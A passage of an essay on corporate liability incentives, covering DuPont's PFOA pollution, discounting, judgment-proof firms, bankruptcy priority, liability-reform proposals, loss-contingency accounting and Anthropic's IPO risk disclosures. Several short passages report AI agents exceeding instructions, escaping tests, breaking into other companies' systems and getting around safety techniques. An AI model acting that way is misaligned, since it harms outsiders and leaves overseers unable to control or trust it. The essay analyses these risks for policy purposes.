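The break-even probability rises again under the managers' own definition of liability. The study counts every later payment as a cost of the 1984 decision, but an incinerator could not have undone the emissions of the previous 32 years. If half of the $97 million was for harm DuPont had already caused, building the incinerator could have saved at most $49 million, and the break-even probability doubles to 39 percent. This correction seems the most important, and it strengthens the study's conclusion.

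They also set the loss of reputation at zero. If that loss had cost DuPont another $100 million in 1984 money, the break-even probability would fall by half. They think the actual loss was much smaller, citing research that companies suffer little reputational damage when they harm outsiders rather than customers or investors.

The weakest number is the one DuPont's managers had in their heads. Nobody knows what chance of being caught they assumed. Shapira and Zingales argue that it was below 19 percent because four unlikely things had to happen:

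- Bilott, who usually defended chemical companies, took the farmers' case.
- DuPont's lawyers wrote candid emails before they understood that the other side could obtain them.
- West Virginia's highest court had just allowed people to sue for the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill.
- The plaintiffs' lawyers spent $70 million of the settlement on a health study with 65,000 participants.

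If each had a 50 percent chance and they were independent, the chance of all four was 6.25 percent.

Almost any outcome looks improbable once someone lists the exact steps that led to it. There were other routes to discovery. A 3M employee had already alerted regulators, and 3M's announcement that it would stop making PFOA drew Bilott's attention to it. The steps were also not fully independent, because a determined lawyer is more likely to uncover damaging emails and secure a large study. If each step had a two-in-three chance, the probability of all four would be about 20 percent, high enough to make the incinerator worth building.

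Still, other evidence suggests that companies expected to get away with it. In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency offered chemical companies reduced penalties if they reported risks they had kept to themselves. It received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined.

It is also unclear how much of this reasoning DuPont's managers did. Shapira and Zingales (2017), an earlier version of the study, described the minutes as "a careful cost-benefit analysis". Schmid priced two ways of cutting emissions but put no figure on the liability, and called the basis for a decision "subjective". The study's main evidence that managers expected an enormous bill is that insiders called PFOA the company's "number one legal issue", a remark it dates to the 1980s in one passage and the early 1990s in another. The calculation shows that polluting was probably profitable,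 but it doesn't show that DuPont polluted for that reason.

DuPont is also only one company, and scholars can study it because lawsuits exposed it. Firms that installed incinerators, or that polluted and were never caught, left no such court record. So the case shows that careful investors can approve of something harmful, even at a respected company with good reason to think long term, but not how often they would.

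### Why the executives escaped

The delay protected the people who made the decision even more than it protected shareholders. By 2003, when the press began to cover PFOA seriously, 19 of the 29 people on DuPont's 1984 board had died or retired. Shapira and Zingales searched news articles for the executives who had sent or received the key documents and found that journalists had linked only Bruce Karrh to the scandal. Karrh was the chief medical officer, and his department had favoured ending the emissions.

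DuPont's later chief executives did well too. Richard Heckert ran the company from 1986 to 1989, and his obituary praised his environmental record. Chad Holliday, who led it for most of the 2000s, went on to chair Bank of America and Shell, and both companies cited his commitment to sustainability.

An incinerator, by contrast, would have reduced DuPont's earnings immediately, and the maximum bonus pool depended on earnings. Even a manager who foresaw the whole scandal would have had little personal reason to build one.

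### Raising the odds and charging for delay

If DuPont's managers thought they had a 6.25 percent chance of paying, sanctions three times as large would have been enough to justify the incinerator. Shapira and Zingales are sceptical of this approach, because a larger fine also gives a company more reason to hide what it knows. They prefer to raise the chance that a company pays and shorten the delay before it does.

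Their main proposal for raising p is to let insiders sue polluters on the public's behalf and keep part of the money. American law already allows this for fraud against the government, where the insider's share is 15 percent, according to the study. On DuPont's $1.14 billion, that would have been about $170 million. Many of its scientists and lawyers knew about PFOA, but speaking up meant risking a job with the biggest employer in town. The authors suspect that a reward in the tens of millions would have persuaded one of them to come forward.

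For t, they propose stronger prejudgment interest, which is interest a court adds to damages for the time a victim has waited. If courts charged compound interest at the discount rate from the day of the decision, the delay would cancel out:

L × (1 + r)^t ÷ (1 + r)^t = L

Most courts add simple interest instead. Over 33 years at 9.8 percent, simple interest multiplies a debt by 4.2 and compound interest by 21.9, so the company would still avoid about four-fifths of the cost. Many plaintiffs get no interest. Most states cap it, and in the DuPont cases the law required plaintiffs seeking interest to show that they had always wanted to settle and that DuPont had never considered it.

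Better interest rules would fix only part of the problem, because interest normally runs from the time the victim has a claim. If the water made someone ill in 2005 and DuPont paid them in 2017, they could receive twelve years of interest. They would receive none for the 21 years between DuPont's decision and the illness, so the claim would still have looked cheap in 1984.

### Fast and slow harms from AI

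Shapira and Zingales conclude that the threat to a company's reputation deters best when harm is immediate, concentrated and certain, and fails when harm is delayed, dispersed and probabilistic. The same distinction helps in assessing expected liability in AI. If an AI agent breaks into another company's computers or a model causes a nationwide outage, people notice the damage within days or weeks. Most lawsuits against AI developers so far concern harms that surfaced quickly, and discounting only slightly reduces the present value of such claims.

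Other harms could take decades to appear. If heavy use of chatbots in childhood damaged people's mental health as adults, or if slightly wrong medical advice raised the rate of some disease, researchers might need years of data to notice. By then the developer might have replaced the model many times.

At a 10 percent discount rate, the careless company's $3 billion in expected damages is worth about $2.7 billion today if it pays after one year, well above the $1 billion it saved by skipping the tests. If it pays after thirty years, the damages are worth about $170 million today.

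## The harm that shareholders never pay for

DuPont could always have paid. It was large enough to afford the $1.14 billion, and in 1984 the bill looked small mainly because it was far off. If an accident does more damage than the company responsible is worth, limited liability lets shareholders escape part of the cost however soon it comes due, so the formula needs a cap:

expected liability = p × min(L, A) ÷ (1 + r)^t

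Here A is the company's assets minus its other debts, which for a listed company is roughly what its shares are worth. The term min(L, A) is the smaller of the damages, L, and those assets, A.

### Why owners may prefer the risk

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how this cap changes behaviour. Someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm loses only $30,000, so liability gives them no more reason to avoid that accident than one causing $30,000 of harm. Shavell applies this to an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is planning a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage. The utility might build the plant when it shouldn't, and then spend too little on running it safely.

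Ideally, a company would keep spending on safety until the next dollar prevented only a dollar of expected harm, but its owners prefer to stop when the next dollar saves them only a dollar. If the possible harm is ten times the company's assets, they stop while another dollar would still prevent $10 of expected harm. In Shavell's model, owners with few enough assets take no care at all.

The problem is smaller when liability depends on negligence. Suppose an AI company with $15 billion in assets could cause a $30 billion accident, and $1 billion of testing would cut the chance from 10 percent to 5 percent. Testing is worthwhile because it would prevent $1.5 billion of expected harm. If the company must pay for any accident, however careful it was, testing saves its owners only 5 percent of $15 billion, or $750 million, so the company skips it. If the company must pay only when it failed to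 test, testing saves its owners the full 10 percent, or $1.5 billion, so the company does it. But courts would have to know which tests a careful developer would run, and Schwarcz and Wolff found little agreement about that.

### A $5 trillion accident

Suppose, for illustration, that a company has a 1 percent chance of causing $5 trillion of harm, and that courts would immediately hold it liable for the full amount. The expected harm is $50 billion.

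If the company is worth $1.5 trillion, as Anthropic was at its offering, its shareholders can lose at most $1.5 trillion. Their expected liability is $15 billion, or 30 percent of the expected harm. If the company is worth $10 billion, their expected liability is $100 million, or 0.2 percent of the expected harm.

| Company's value | Expected liability | Share of expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $0.1 billion | 0.2% |
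| $183 billion (Anthropic, September 2025) | $1.8 billion | 3.7% |
| $1.5 trillion (Anthropic, November 2026) | $15 billion | 30% |
| $5 trillion | $50 billion | 100% |

A higher valuation strengthens the incentive because the owners have more to lose. Over fourteen months, the most that Anthropic's owners would have paid to remove this hypothetical danger rose about eightfold. If AI share prices fell by half, the incentive would also fall by half, even though the models would be just as dangerous.

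The cap also affects whether a company launches a dangerous model at all. If a launch carries a 1 percent chance of losing everything, the owners of the $1.5 trillion company gain from it as long as it adds more than about $15 billion to the company's value. For the $10 billion company, about $100 million is enough. The expected harm is $50 billion in both cases. A company that will be nearly worthless if a rival launches first has even less to lose.

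For most accidents, the cap makes no difference to the largest developers. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States. A company worth $1.5 trillion could in principle cover the damage from Katrina, but less than a tenth of the cost of the pandemic. The $10 billion company could cover only 8 percent of the damage from Katrina.

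### Who gets paid in a bankruptcy

Victims of a $5 trillion accident might receive far less than Anthropic's market value of $1.5 trillion. The company received about $79 billion from its offering, and most of its value reflects investors' hope of future profits, much of which would disappear after such an accident. Shareholders would still lose everything, so the deterrent would be the same as if victims could collect the full $1.5 trillion.

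Injured people would also have to share the company's assets with other creditors. In an American bankruptcy, lenders with collateral are paid first, up to the collateral's value, followed by the costs of the bankruptcy and some wages and taxes. Injured people then split what remains with lenders without collateral, suppliers and other unsecured creditors, in proportion to what each is owed, and shareholders are paid last.

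Anthropic has only $6.2 billion of debt, but Ortutay reports that it has signed leases and other deals committing it to spend $900 billion on computing power and infrastructure, including $70 billion within a year. A bankrupt company can usually walk away from such contracts, and the suppliers can then claim for their losses alongside the victims. Those losses would be well below $900 billion, because suppliers could rent the computers to someone else and bankruptcy law limits what landlords can claim. Suppose a bankrupt developer had $200 billion left, no secured loans, and $500 billion of claims from victims:

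| Suppliers' claims | Payment per dollar owed | Victims receive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 cents | $200 billion |
| $100 billion | 33 cents | $167 billion |
| $300 billion | 25 cents | $125 billion |
| $900 billion | 14 cents | $71 billion |

Victims could recover less if the developer kept operating. To keep a computing contract in bankruptcy, a company generally has to pay everything it owes under that contract. Suppliers the developer still needed would therefore receive full payment, while victims would receive only a small fraction of their claims.

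Hansmann and Kraakman argue in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* that this ranking makes the judgment-proof problem worse. Suppose a company has $100 billion of assets. If shareholders provided all the money, an accident can cost them up to $100 billion. If half came from secured loans, it can cost them only $50 billion, and the lenders are paid before the victims. Companies with dangerous products therefore have an incentive to borrow heavily against their assets.

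Companies don't seem to use secured debt to shift losses onto tort claimants. Listokin (2008), in *Is Secured Debt Used to Redistribute Value from Tort Claimants in Bankruptcy*, examined 5,592 listed American manufacturers. Secured loans averaged 31 percent of total debt at companies without unusual legal risk, 11 percent at ten cigarette makers and 15 percent at six companies with large asbestos liabilities. After adjusting for size, profits and other differences, the share at tobacco and asbestos companies was 25 percentage points lower than expected. Secured loans made up 7 percent of debt at six companies the year before they filed for bankruptcy over mass torts, against 30 percent at 50 companies that failed for other reasons.

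The samples are tiny, but the difference is large and the opposite of what the theory predicts. Listokin suggests that these businesses were healthy apart from the lawsuits and expected to survive bankruptcy, whereas secured lenders tend to prefer selling a company off. Some scholars want to move victims ahead of secured lenders, so that lenders would charge dangerous companies more. Listokin thinks his results weaken the case for this change, though he accepts that it would still deter more harm than the current ranking.

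He also concludes that companies are very unlikely to try more radical ways of avoiding liability. That doesn't follow, because a company can protect its assets without borrowing, by moving its dangerous activities into a separate company. Johnson & Johnson later tried something similar when it sent a subsidiary into bankruptcy to resolve its talc claims.

### Moving the danger to another company

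In 1973 Allied Chemical handed production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company owned by two of its former employees. Kepone dust covered the floor of the plant, and fumes sometimes stopped traffic nearby. The US Environmental Protection Agency fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but the company was worth $32, according to *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999). Allied itself was also dumping Kepone in the James River, and a federal judge fined it $13.2 million in 1976.

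Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for the same behaviour across the American economy. They studied hazards such as workplace carcinogens, which cause disease long after exposure and lead to large damages. They used regressions to analyse how quickly small firms entered different industries between 1967 and 1980, when American courts were making it easier to sue. Small firms formed noticeably faster in hazardous industries than the general trend would predict. Barney, Edwards and Ringleb, in *Organizational Responses To Legal Liability*, likewise found that companies whose workers handled hazardous materials were more likely to outsource stages of production, and that small firms did more of the work.

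These results fit the theory, but other changes in the 1970s, such as new workplace safety rules, could also have favoured small firms. Hansmann and Kraakman note that Ringleb and Wiggins did not report how many of the new firms were subsidiaries of larger ones. There is also contrary evidence from a 2002 study by Richard Brooks, cited by Listokin, which found that companies expanded their own operations when liability for environmental damage increased.

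In *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, Alberini and Austin tried to measure the harm itself by comparing chemical spills from 1987 to 1995 in states that made polluters pay for clean-up however careful they had been and in states that required proof of negligence. The number of states with the stricter rule rose from 27 to 40 in that time. At first the rule seemed not to help, but states with worse spills were more likely to adopt it. After accounting for this, they found that the rule made spills less severe. They also found signs that companies had passed riskier processes to small firms on which the law had little effect, though the number of small firms had not necessarily grown.

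The cleanest test comes from *United States v. Bestfoods*, a 1998 case in which the US Supreme Court decided that a parent company does not have to pay for cleaning up a subsidiary's pollution merely because it owns and oversees the subsidiary. Lower courts in some parts of the country had previously held parents liable more readily. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) compared plants whose parents gained protection from the ruling with plants whose parents already had it. Toxic emissions rose by 5 to 9 percent at the newly protected plants. Production did not rise, so the increase seems to have come from spending less on pollution control.

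A 2009 ruling by a federal appeals court changed the law in the opposite direction. Apex Oil argued that its bankruptcy had ended its duty to clean up an old refinery site in Illinois, but the court disagreed. In *Bankruptcy Claim Dischargeability and Public Externalities*, Ohlrogge found that companies in the states the ruling covered reduced their toxic emissions relative to companies elsewhere.

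So companies seem to be less careful when somebody else will pay for the damage. An increase of 5 to 9 percent is modest, though, and most of these companies would not have faced damages many times their value. Nobody has data on an accident that causes trillions of dollars in damage, where the theory predicts the largest effect. A developer could copy Allied by giving its most dangerous work to a small contractor or a thinly funded subsidiary, but frontier models need so much computing power that a company with very little money is unlikely to train one. Smaller firms could still adapt and sell these models.

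### When nobody is left to sue

Some harms would cost shareholders nothing in damages, whatever the company was worth. If a model killed everyone, there would be no plaintiffs or courts. A war or collapse that stopped the legal system from working would have much the same effect. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, calls such harms "practically non-compensable" in an interview on the AXRP podcast, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. He also includes harms that would bankrupt the company, such as killing a million people.

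For human extinction, the p in the formula is zero. Even investors who fear extinction have no financial reason to mark down the responsible company. Selling its shares wouldn't protect them, because the proceeds, or any other shares they bought with them, would be worthless too. A developer with a 1 percent chance of killing everyone could have the same share price as one with no chance of doing so.

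### Making someone else pay

Shavell listed several remedies, including compulsory insurance, safety rules, criminal penalties and minimum assets for anyone doing dangerous work. He considered them all imperfect. A minimum-assets rule, for example, would shut out a chemical company that could easily afford the $100,000 of harm it was likely to cause but not the millions it might cause.

**Shareholders.** Hansmann and Kraakman propose ending limited liability for injuries. If a company could not fully pay its victims, its shareholders would owe the rest in proportion to their holdings. Anthropic has roughly 18 billion shares, so in the $5 trillion example the unpaid $3.5 trillion would be about $194 a share. Someone who bought 100 shares for $8,300 would lose that and owe another $19,400. If every shareholder could pay, the expected liability would rise from $15 billion to $50 billion, and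 the discount would rise from about $0.83 to $2.77 a share.

Grundfest (1992), in *The Limited Future of Unlimited Liability*, replied that capital markets would defeat the rule. Investors whom American courts couldn't reach would buy the dangerous companies' shares, and everyone else would hold safe ones. He described four ways this could happen:

- Companies could raise money through convertible bonds and similar securities that are not legally shares.
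- Banks could set up funds that owned nothing but one risky company's shares.
- Small shareholders would owe too little to be worth chasing.
- Foreign shareholders could live in countries that refused to enforce the debt.

In *Do the Capital Markets Compel Limited Liability*, Hansmann and Kraakman (1992) answered that courts could treat disguised shares as shares and charge a fund's investors directly, and that Congress could put all the claims in one court and make shareholders who refused to pay cover the cost of collection. They thought foreign investors were the hardest case, and suggested requiring companies in risky industries to have perhaps 60 percent of their shareholders within reach of American courts, unless they bought a great deal of insurance.

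Those answers seem good enough for the funds and the disguised shares, which exist only to avoid the rule. The foreign ownership limit is much harder to imagine for AI developers, which need enormous sums and have taken money from sovereign wealth funds in Singapore and Qatar. Congress would also have to pass a law making millions of small savers liable for an AI disaster. Even under unlimited liability, personal bankruptcy would limit what each shareholder pays, as Hansmann and Kraakman acknowledge.

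LoPucki's *Against Limited Liability* proposes making only the people who control a company liable for the harm it does. Victims could usually recover in one lawsuit instead of thousands. Liability would fall on whoever was in control when the company did wrong, not when the harm appeared. That timing would have mattered for DuPont, where most of the responsible directors had died or retired before the scandal. It is less clear who would pay at a listed developer with no controlling shareholder. No individual could cover trillions of dollars in damages, but controllers who could lose their whole fortune would have a strong reason to be careful.

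Under Friedman's plan, if a frontier developer couldn't pay for a catastrophe, the others would have to cover the shortfall. Each would pay according to how risky it was, judged by measures such as computing power and AI revenue. American states already do something similar when an insurer fails. Friedman hopes that developers would then watch each other, share safety tools and agree on outside audits, and he suggests an antitrust exemption to allow this cooperation.

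Companies might take more risks if their rivals had to pay for the harm. Friedman's simplest answer is to make the responsible company spend everything it has first. Its owners would then be no better off than under current law, and its competitors would pay the remaining costs, which now fall on victims.

But the $10 billion company in the earlier example would still have only $10 billion to lose. Its rivals would become responsible for the other $4.99 trillion, and it isn't obvious how they would make it act safely. They would have no power over foreign developers outside the scheme. A catastrophe big enough to bankrupt one AI company would probably also sharply lower the share prices of the rest, so the guarantee would have much less money behind it than today's valuations suggest.

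Weil's is the only one of these proposals that deals with extinction. When a company causes a small accident that could have been much worse, he would have the court add punitive damages (money beyond the victim's own loss) for the disaster that didn't happen. The company would then pay while it was still solvent and the courts still worked.

Weil imagines an AI system with a 0.01 percent chance of killing a million people and a 0.0001 percent chance of killing everyone. The expected toll is 100 deaths from the first risk and about 8,000 from the second. At $10 million a life, a figure American regulators use, the total is $81 billion. Courts would spread it over the smaller accidents the system was likely to cause, charging most where the precautions that would have prevented the accident would also have made the disaster less likely. If there were ten such accidents, the average charge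 would be $8.1 billion. Investors could price that, and would have reason to do so before the first accident.

The attack on Hugging Face looks like the kind of case Weil has in mind, since it did modest damage but a similar failure might do much more. Current law would not allow anything like $8.1 billion for it. Courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court has indicated that awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages will rarely be constitutional. Punitive damages for an accident that caused $10 million of harm could therefore add perhaps $90 million.

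Juries would also have to estimate how likely disasters are, which experts disagree about wildly. Weil thinks rough estimates would be enough, provided juries didn't consistently guess too high or too low. A more serious difficulty is that his plan needs a smaller accident to happen first. If a model's first serious failure were the catastrophe itself, there would be no earlier case in which to charge the developer for that risk.

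## What investors are told about legal risk

Shareholders can price a claim only if they know about it, and DuPont's shareholders in 1984 knew almost nothing about PFOA. Public companies in the United States have to describe their legal risks in two parts of their filings. The financial statements follow a rule on loss contingencies, which are possible future losses, such as those from a pending lawsuit. The risk factors section separately lists what could hurt the investment.

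### When a lawsuit reaches the accounts

The accounting rule dates from 1975, and *AU Section 337B*, from the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, reproduces its main paragraphs. A company first judges how likely a loss is. "Probable" means likely to occur, "remote" means the chance is slight, and "reasonably possible" covers everything in between. The company's obligations then depend on whether it can estimate the amount.

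| Chance of a loss | Company can estimate it | Company cannot estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Probable | Record a reserve and disclose | Disclose |
| Reasonably possible | Disclose, with an estimate or range | Disclose, and say no estimate is possible |
| Remote | Nothing | Nothing |

A reserve is an expense that a company records before it pays. Recording one sets no money aside, as Deloitte's *Loss Contingencies and Commitments* stresses, so it does not help victims if the company later fails. The accounting rule gives no percentages for its categories of likelihood, and a lawsuit does not by itself require a reserve.

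The reserve can be very different from the expected liability. Suppose a company has a 40 percent chance of losing a $10 billion lawsuit. Its expected liability is $4 billion before discounting, but its reserve is zero because the loss is not "likely". If the chance is 80 percent instead, the expected liability is $8 billion and the reserve rises to $10 billion. If the company will probably lose between $2 billion and $10 billion, and no figure in that range is a better estimate than the rest, it records the lowest, $2 billion (KPMG, *Contingencies, commitments and guarantees*, 2025).

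Companies record no reserve for an accident that hasn't happened yet, because the rule covers only conditions that already exist. The careless company in the two-company example would record nothing for its 10 percent chance of owing $30 billion.

A latent liability does have an existing cause, but if no potential claimant has shown awareness of a claim, the rule lets the company stay silent unless it thinks that someone will probably bring one and might win. A company that hides a harm well therefore has less to disclose. DuPont's neighbours did not know what was in their water, so the company could probably have left PFOA out of its 1984 accounts without breaking this rule.

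Accountants are stricter about tax. Deloitte gives the example of a company that has failed to collect sales tax for fifteen years and thinks the authorities are unlikely to notice. It must record the debt as if the authorities knew all the facts. Under the same assumption, a company with a latent liability would have to ask what its victims would claim if they had read its internal documents. (The comparison isn't perfect, since a statute fixes the tax, while a company can honestly dispute whether its chemical made anyone ill.)

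The board that writes American accounting rules once proposed making companies disclose some remote losses if they could be severe, but it never adopted the change, according to Deloitte's *History of Guidance on Contingencies*. An obvious objection to publishing estimates is that plaintiffs would treat them as a minimum offer. Deloitte's *Contingencies, Loss Recoveries, and Guarantees* notes that staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission often challenge companies that record a large loss after disclosing nothing about it in earlier filings.

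### 3M's missing reserve

In 2008 the manufacturer 3M bought Aearo Technologies, whose earplugs it continued to sell to the US military until 2015. Veterans sued, alleging that the earplugs caused hearing loss and tinnitus and that 3M knew they were defective. By February 2022 there were about 300,000 plaintiffs, and 3M had lost more than half of the completed trials. It still had no reserve for the claims and gave no estimate of the loss, because it considered a loss neither probable nor estimable (Sutherland, 2022, *3M Adds Another Legal Worry to Its Pile of Headaches*).

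Outsiders had little information for estimating what the earplug lawsuits would cost 3M. Steve Tusa of JPMorgan got about $1 billion by counting only the active cases and assuming modest awards. He then multiplied the average award so far, $17 million, by all 300,000 plaintiffs and a 30 percent chance of winning, and got $1.5 trillion, more than sixteen times what 3M was worth. Nobody took the second figure as a forecast. Most analysts left the earplug lawsuits out of their estimates.

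In July 2022, Aearo filed for bankruptcy and 3M agreed to fund a trust for the claims. 3M's *Form 8-K* (2022) reports a $1.2 billion charge for the trust. A judge dismissed the bankruptcy in June 2023, and in August 3M agreed to pay $6 billion by 2029, which it estimated had a present value of $5.3 billion. 3M (2023) put its existing reserve at about $1.1 billion, so just before the settlement its accounts showed roughly a fifth of the cost.

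The analysts who did make estimates erred in the other direction, putting 3M's liability above what it agreed to pay. Bloomberg Intelligence had estimated up to $9.5 billion and Barclays about $8 billion (Feeley and Beene, 2023, *3M agrees to pay $5.5 billion over defective military earplugs*). The shares rose 1.5 percent when news of the deal leaked and another 1.9 percent the next morning (Insurance Journal, 2023, *3M to Pay $6 Billion to Settle Military Earplug Lawsuits*). The estimates may still have been reasonable, since 3M might have lost far more at trial.

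### Why risky shares earned more

In *Intangible Liabilities*, Verriest and Boustanifar (2026) use 3M to illustrate obligations that worry investors but don't appear on the balance sheet. To measure these obligations across the market, they compiled 569 words and phrases, including "class action", "product liability" and "settlement", and counted how often they appeared in the annual reports of US-listed companies since the mid-1990s. The sample covers more than 112,000 firm-years (one company in one year).

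The count was higher in industries such as tobacco, insurance and pharmaceuticals, but it also varied a lot between companies in the same industry. Companies with high counts were more likely to face class actions and bad press later, and their share prices were more likely to crash. Investors seem to have taken this into account, because these companies' shares were cheaper relative to measures of their size and earnings. The count in *Intangible Liabilities* was also higher for larger companies and for those whose share prices fluctuated more.

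An investor who bought shares in the companies with the highest counts and sold shares in those with the lowest would have earned about 3 percent a year, after adjusting for common risk factors and industry. If investors had neglected legal risk, the exposed companies' shares would have been overpriced, and this strategy would have lost money as the lawsuits arrived.

One explanation is that investors demand a higher return for holding risky shares, which lowers the price they will pay. A share that earns $10 a year forever is worth $125 to an investor who wants an 8 percent return and about $91 to one who wants 11 percent. The real discount would be smaller because no company's legal exposure stays the same forever. But a large fund can spread out this risk, so it should ask for a higher return only if lawsuits tend to go badly for many companies at the same time. That could happen if judges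 generally became friendlier to plaintiffs.

The other possible explanation is that investors overestimate the cost of lawsuits, as the analysts did with 3M's earplugs, and the shares then do well when the cost turns out lower than they feared. Either way, legal risk makes it more expensive for a company to raise money, as market discipline requires. The effect is less dependable if it comes from pessimism, because investors could learn to correct it.

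Research on "sin" stocks, such as those of tobacco and gambling companies, hasn't settled the matter. Boustanifar and Schwarz also used the text of annual reports, and found that a portfolio weighted towards the most sinful companies earned an extra 5 percent a year. They link the gain to litigation risk and think neither mispricing nor crash risk explains it. But the gain disappeared when they weighted the companies equally or by size. Luo and Balvers, in *Social Screens and Systematic Investor Boycott Risk*, attribute the extra return on sin stocks to investors boycotting them, and find that litigation risk cannot readily explain it.

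Verriest and Boustanifar's count also covers only what companies write. A company that kept a danger secret would score as safe.

### Knowing the danger but not the amount

Investors can know that a company faces claims and still misjudge the total. *Asbestos and Environmental Reserves Increases and Shareholder Wealth* (Colquitt, Hoyt and McCullough, 2002) tested this on American insurers, which owed money on old policies covering asbestos and pollution. Their reserves were publicly known to be too low. In 1995 the rating agency Standard & Poor's estimated the industry's environmental liability at $40 billion to $60 billion, against about $12 billion in reserves.

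If investors had already worked out what each insurer owed, the share price should not have moved when an insurer admitted it. Colquitt and colleagues collected 16 announcements of higher reserves between 1992 and 2000 and measured the abnormal return over two days for the insurers with traded shares. These are some of them:

| Insurer | Date | Added to reserves | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|
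| CNA | February 1993 | $1.5 billion | −3.5% |
| Aetna | July 1995 | $750 million | −2.5% |
| Cigna | October 1995 | $1.2 billion | −1.1% |
| American Re | January 1996 | $587 million | +1.0% (could be chance) |
| Allstate | October 1996 | $245 million | +2.2% |
| ITT Hartford | October 1996 | $543 million | −1.2% |

Four of the six announcements measured from 1992 to 1995 brought a statistically significant fall in share price. When CNA raised its reserves after deciding to settle with a company facing tens of thousands of asbestos claims, its rivals' shares fell too, Travelers by 3.3 percent and Cigna by 2.5 percent. Investors probably concluded that other insurers would also have to pay more.

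State regulators then required insurers to publish five years of figures on their payments and reserves for these claims, starting with the 1995 accounts. None of the next three announcements had a significant effect on the share price, which suggests investors had used the figures. Three cases can't prove much, especially as one of the increases was only $134 million. ITT Hartford's shares fell later in 1996 despite the new figures, and an announcement by AIG in 2000 brought a fall of 5.3 percent.

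Colquitt and colleagues conclude that investors cannot consistently detect large errors in reserves. They also point out that an insurer has an incentive to delay admitting a shortfall if the admission will lower its share price.

### Anthropic's 93 pages

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published its filing for a stock market listing. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that 93 of its 335 pages cover risk factors, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing. *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) puts the section at about 30 percent of the filing's words.

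Some of the warnings are routine, such as losing key staff. Others are more unusual for a company selling shares:

- Advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse it or let it act with great autonomy.
- Anthropic's models write much of its code and do some of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work.
- The models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, which may make it harder to measure how safe they are.
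- A serious accident at another developer could cause a backlash that hurts Anthropic too.
- The insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover a catastrophe.
- Anthropic's own public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation".

The last warning is realistic, because Anthropic's published safety research could help a plaintiff prove that it foresaw a harm.

Investors can learn from this list what might go wrong, but they would struggle to estimate the cost. Calculating expected liability requires a probability, an amount and a date. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Ortutay, Chakravorti and Nolan, 2026) quotes warnings from the filing, none of which includes any of these for an accident. American rules require a discussion of the material risks, and a short summary if it runs past fifteen pages, but not these estimates.

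Nolan mentions one probability from outside the filing, an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the chance of AI destroying humanity is between 10 and 25 percent. But shareholders have no financial reason to price extinction.

The warning about insurance is more useful. If insurers could not cover a catastrophe, the company would bear the loss, up to its full value.

Brian Mulberry, a strategist at Zacks Investment Research whom Ortutay interviewed, praised the openness that American rules require of listed companies. He is right that few private companies would publish such a list. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* considers rogue AI an operational risk that can lead to legal liability and that grows as agents gain access to real systems. To price that risk, investors would need figures such as how often agents exceeded their instructions,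 how much damage they did and what the company paid. Insurers had to publish similar figures about asbestos from 1996.

The length of a company's risk disclosures is also a poor guide to danger. A company that has warned investors about a risk is harder to sue for hiding it, so its lawyers have a strong reason to add more warnings. Under a count like Verriest and Boustanifar's, a candid developer might look riskier than a secretive one.

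Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, objects instead that the filing covers the risks AI poses to Anthropic's shareholders but not to everyone else. He proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", covering harm to outsiders. Investors could use it too, since liability starts with harm to outsiders.

### Twenty-seven incidents or eighty

Of the 80-odd losses of control that California alleges OpenAI acknowledged to investigators, the company had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua.

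Suppose the careless company published 27 of its 80 incidents, and outsiders judged its danger by the published count. They would estimate the chance of an accident at about 3.4 percent instead of 10 percent, and the expected liability at about $1 billion instead of $3 billion. Skipping the tests also saved the company $1 billion, so it would look as valuable as the careful one.

This is only an allegation, and the incidents OpenAI didn't publish may have been trivial. Counting incidents also treats an agent that briefly reached the internet the same as one that broke into another company. Even so, the larger number became public only through a state investigation. California served its subpoena on 30 September and published the figure in its complaint on 16 November, ten days after OpenAI reportedly raised $11 billion. OpenAI's investors may already have known the number from their own checks.

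A stock market listing would not necessarily have forced OpenAI to disclose every incident. If an agent escapes a test and harms nobody outside the company, there is no one to bring a claim, so there is usually no loss contingency. But OpenAI would have had to be more careful about what it did say, because shareholders can sue over misleading statements.

### Suing over silence

When a disaster makes a company's shares fall, shareholders often sue, arguing that the company misled them about the danger. Under the main American anti-fraud rule, they must show that the company knowingly or recklessly said something materially misleading, and that they lost money when the truth came out. They don't have to prove they read the statement if the shares traded in an efficient market, because courts presume the price reflected it.

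In 2010 an explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Shareholders alleged that Massey had misrepresented its safety record, and the company that had since bought Massey settled for $265 million.

A similar lawsuit could add to what the careless company owes. Suppose it falsely tells investors that it has tested its models, and its shares trade at $99. Then the accident leaves it owing $30 billion, and the price falls to $70. If investors bought 300 million shares after the false statement and still hold them, they have lost $8.7 billion. The company would argue that it owes them only $2 a share, or $600 million, because they would still have paid $97 had they known the truth. Courts have disagreed about how much of such a fall investors can recover. With a 10 percent chance of an accident, the false statement adds between $60 million and $870 million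 to the company's expected liability.

In 2024 the US Supreme Court ruled that a company's omission violates Rule 10b-5(b), a federal securities fraud rule, only if it makes something the company said misleading. Buyers in a new offering have more protection, since they can sue over the omission of facts that the filing had to include, without proving intent.

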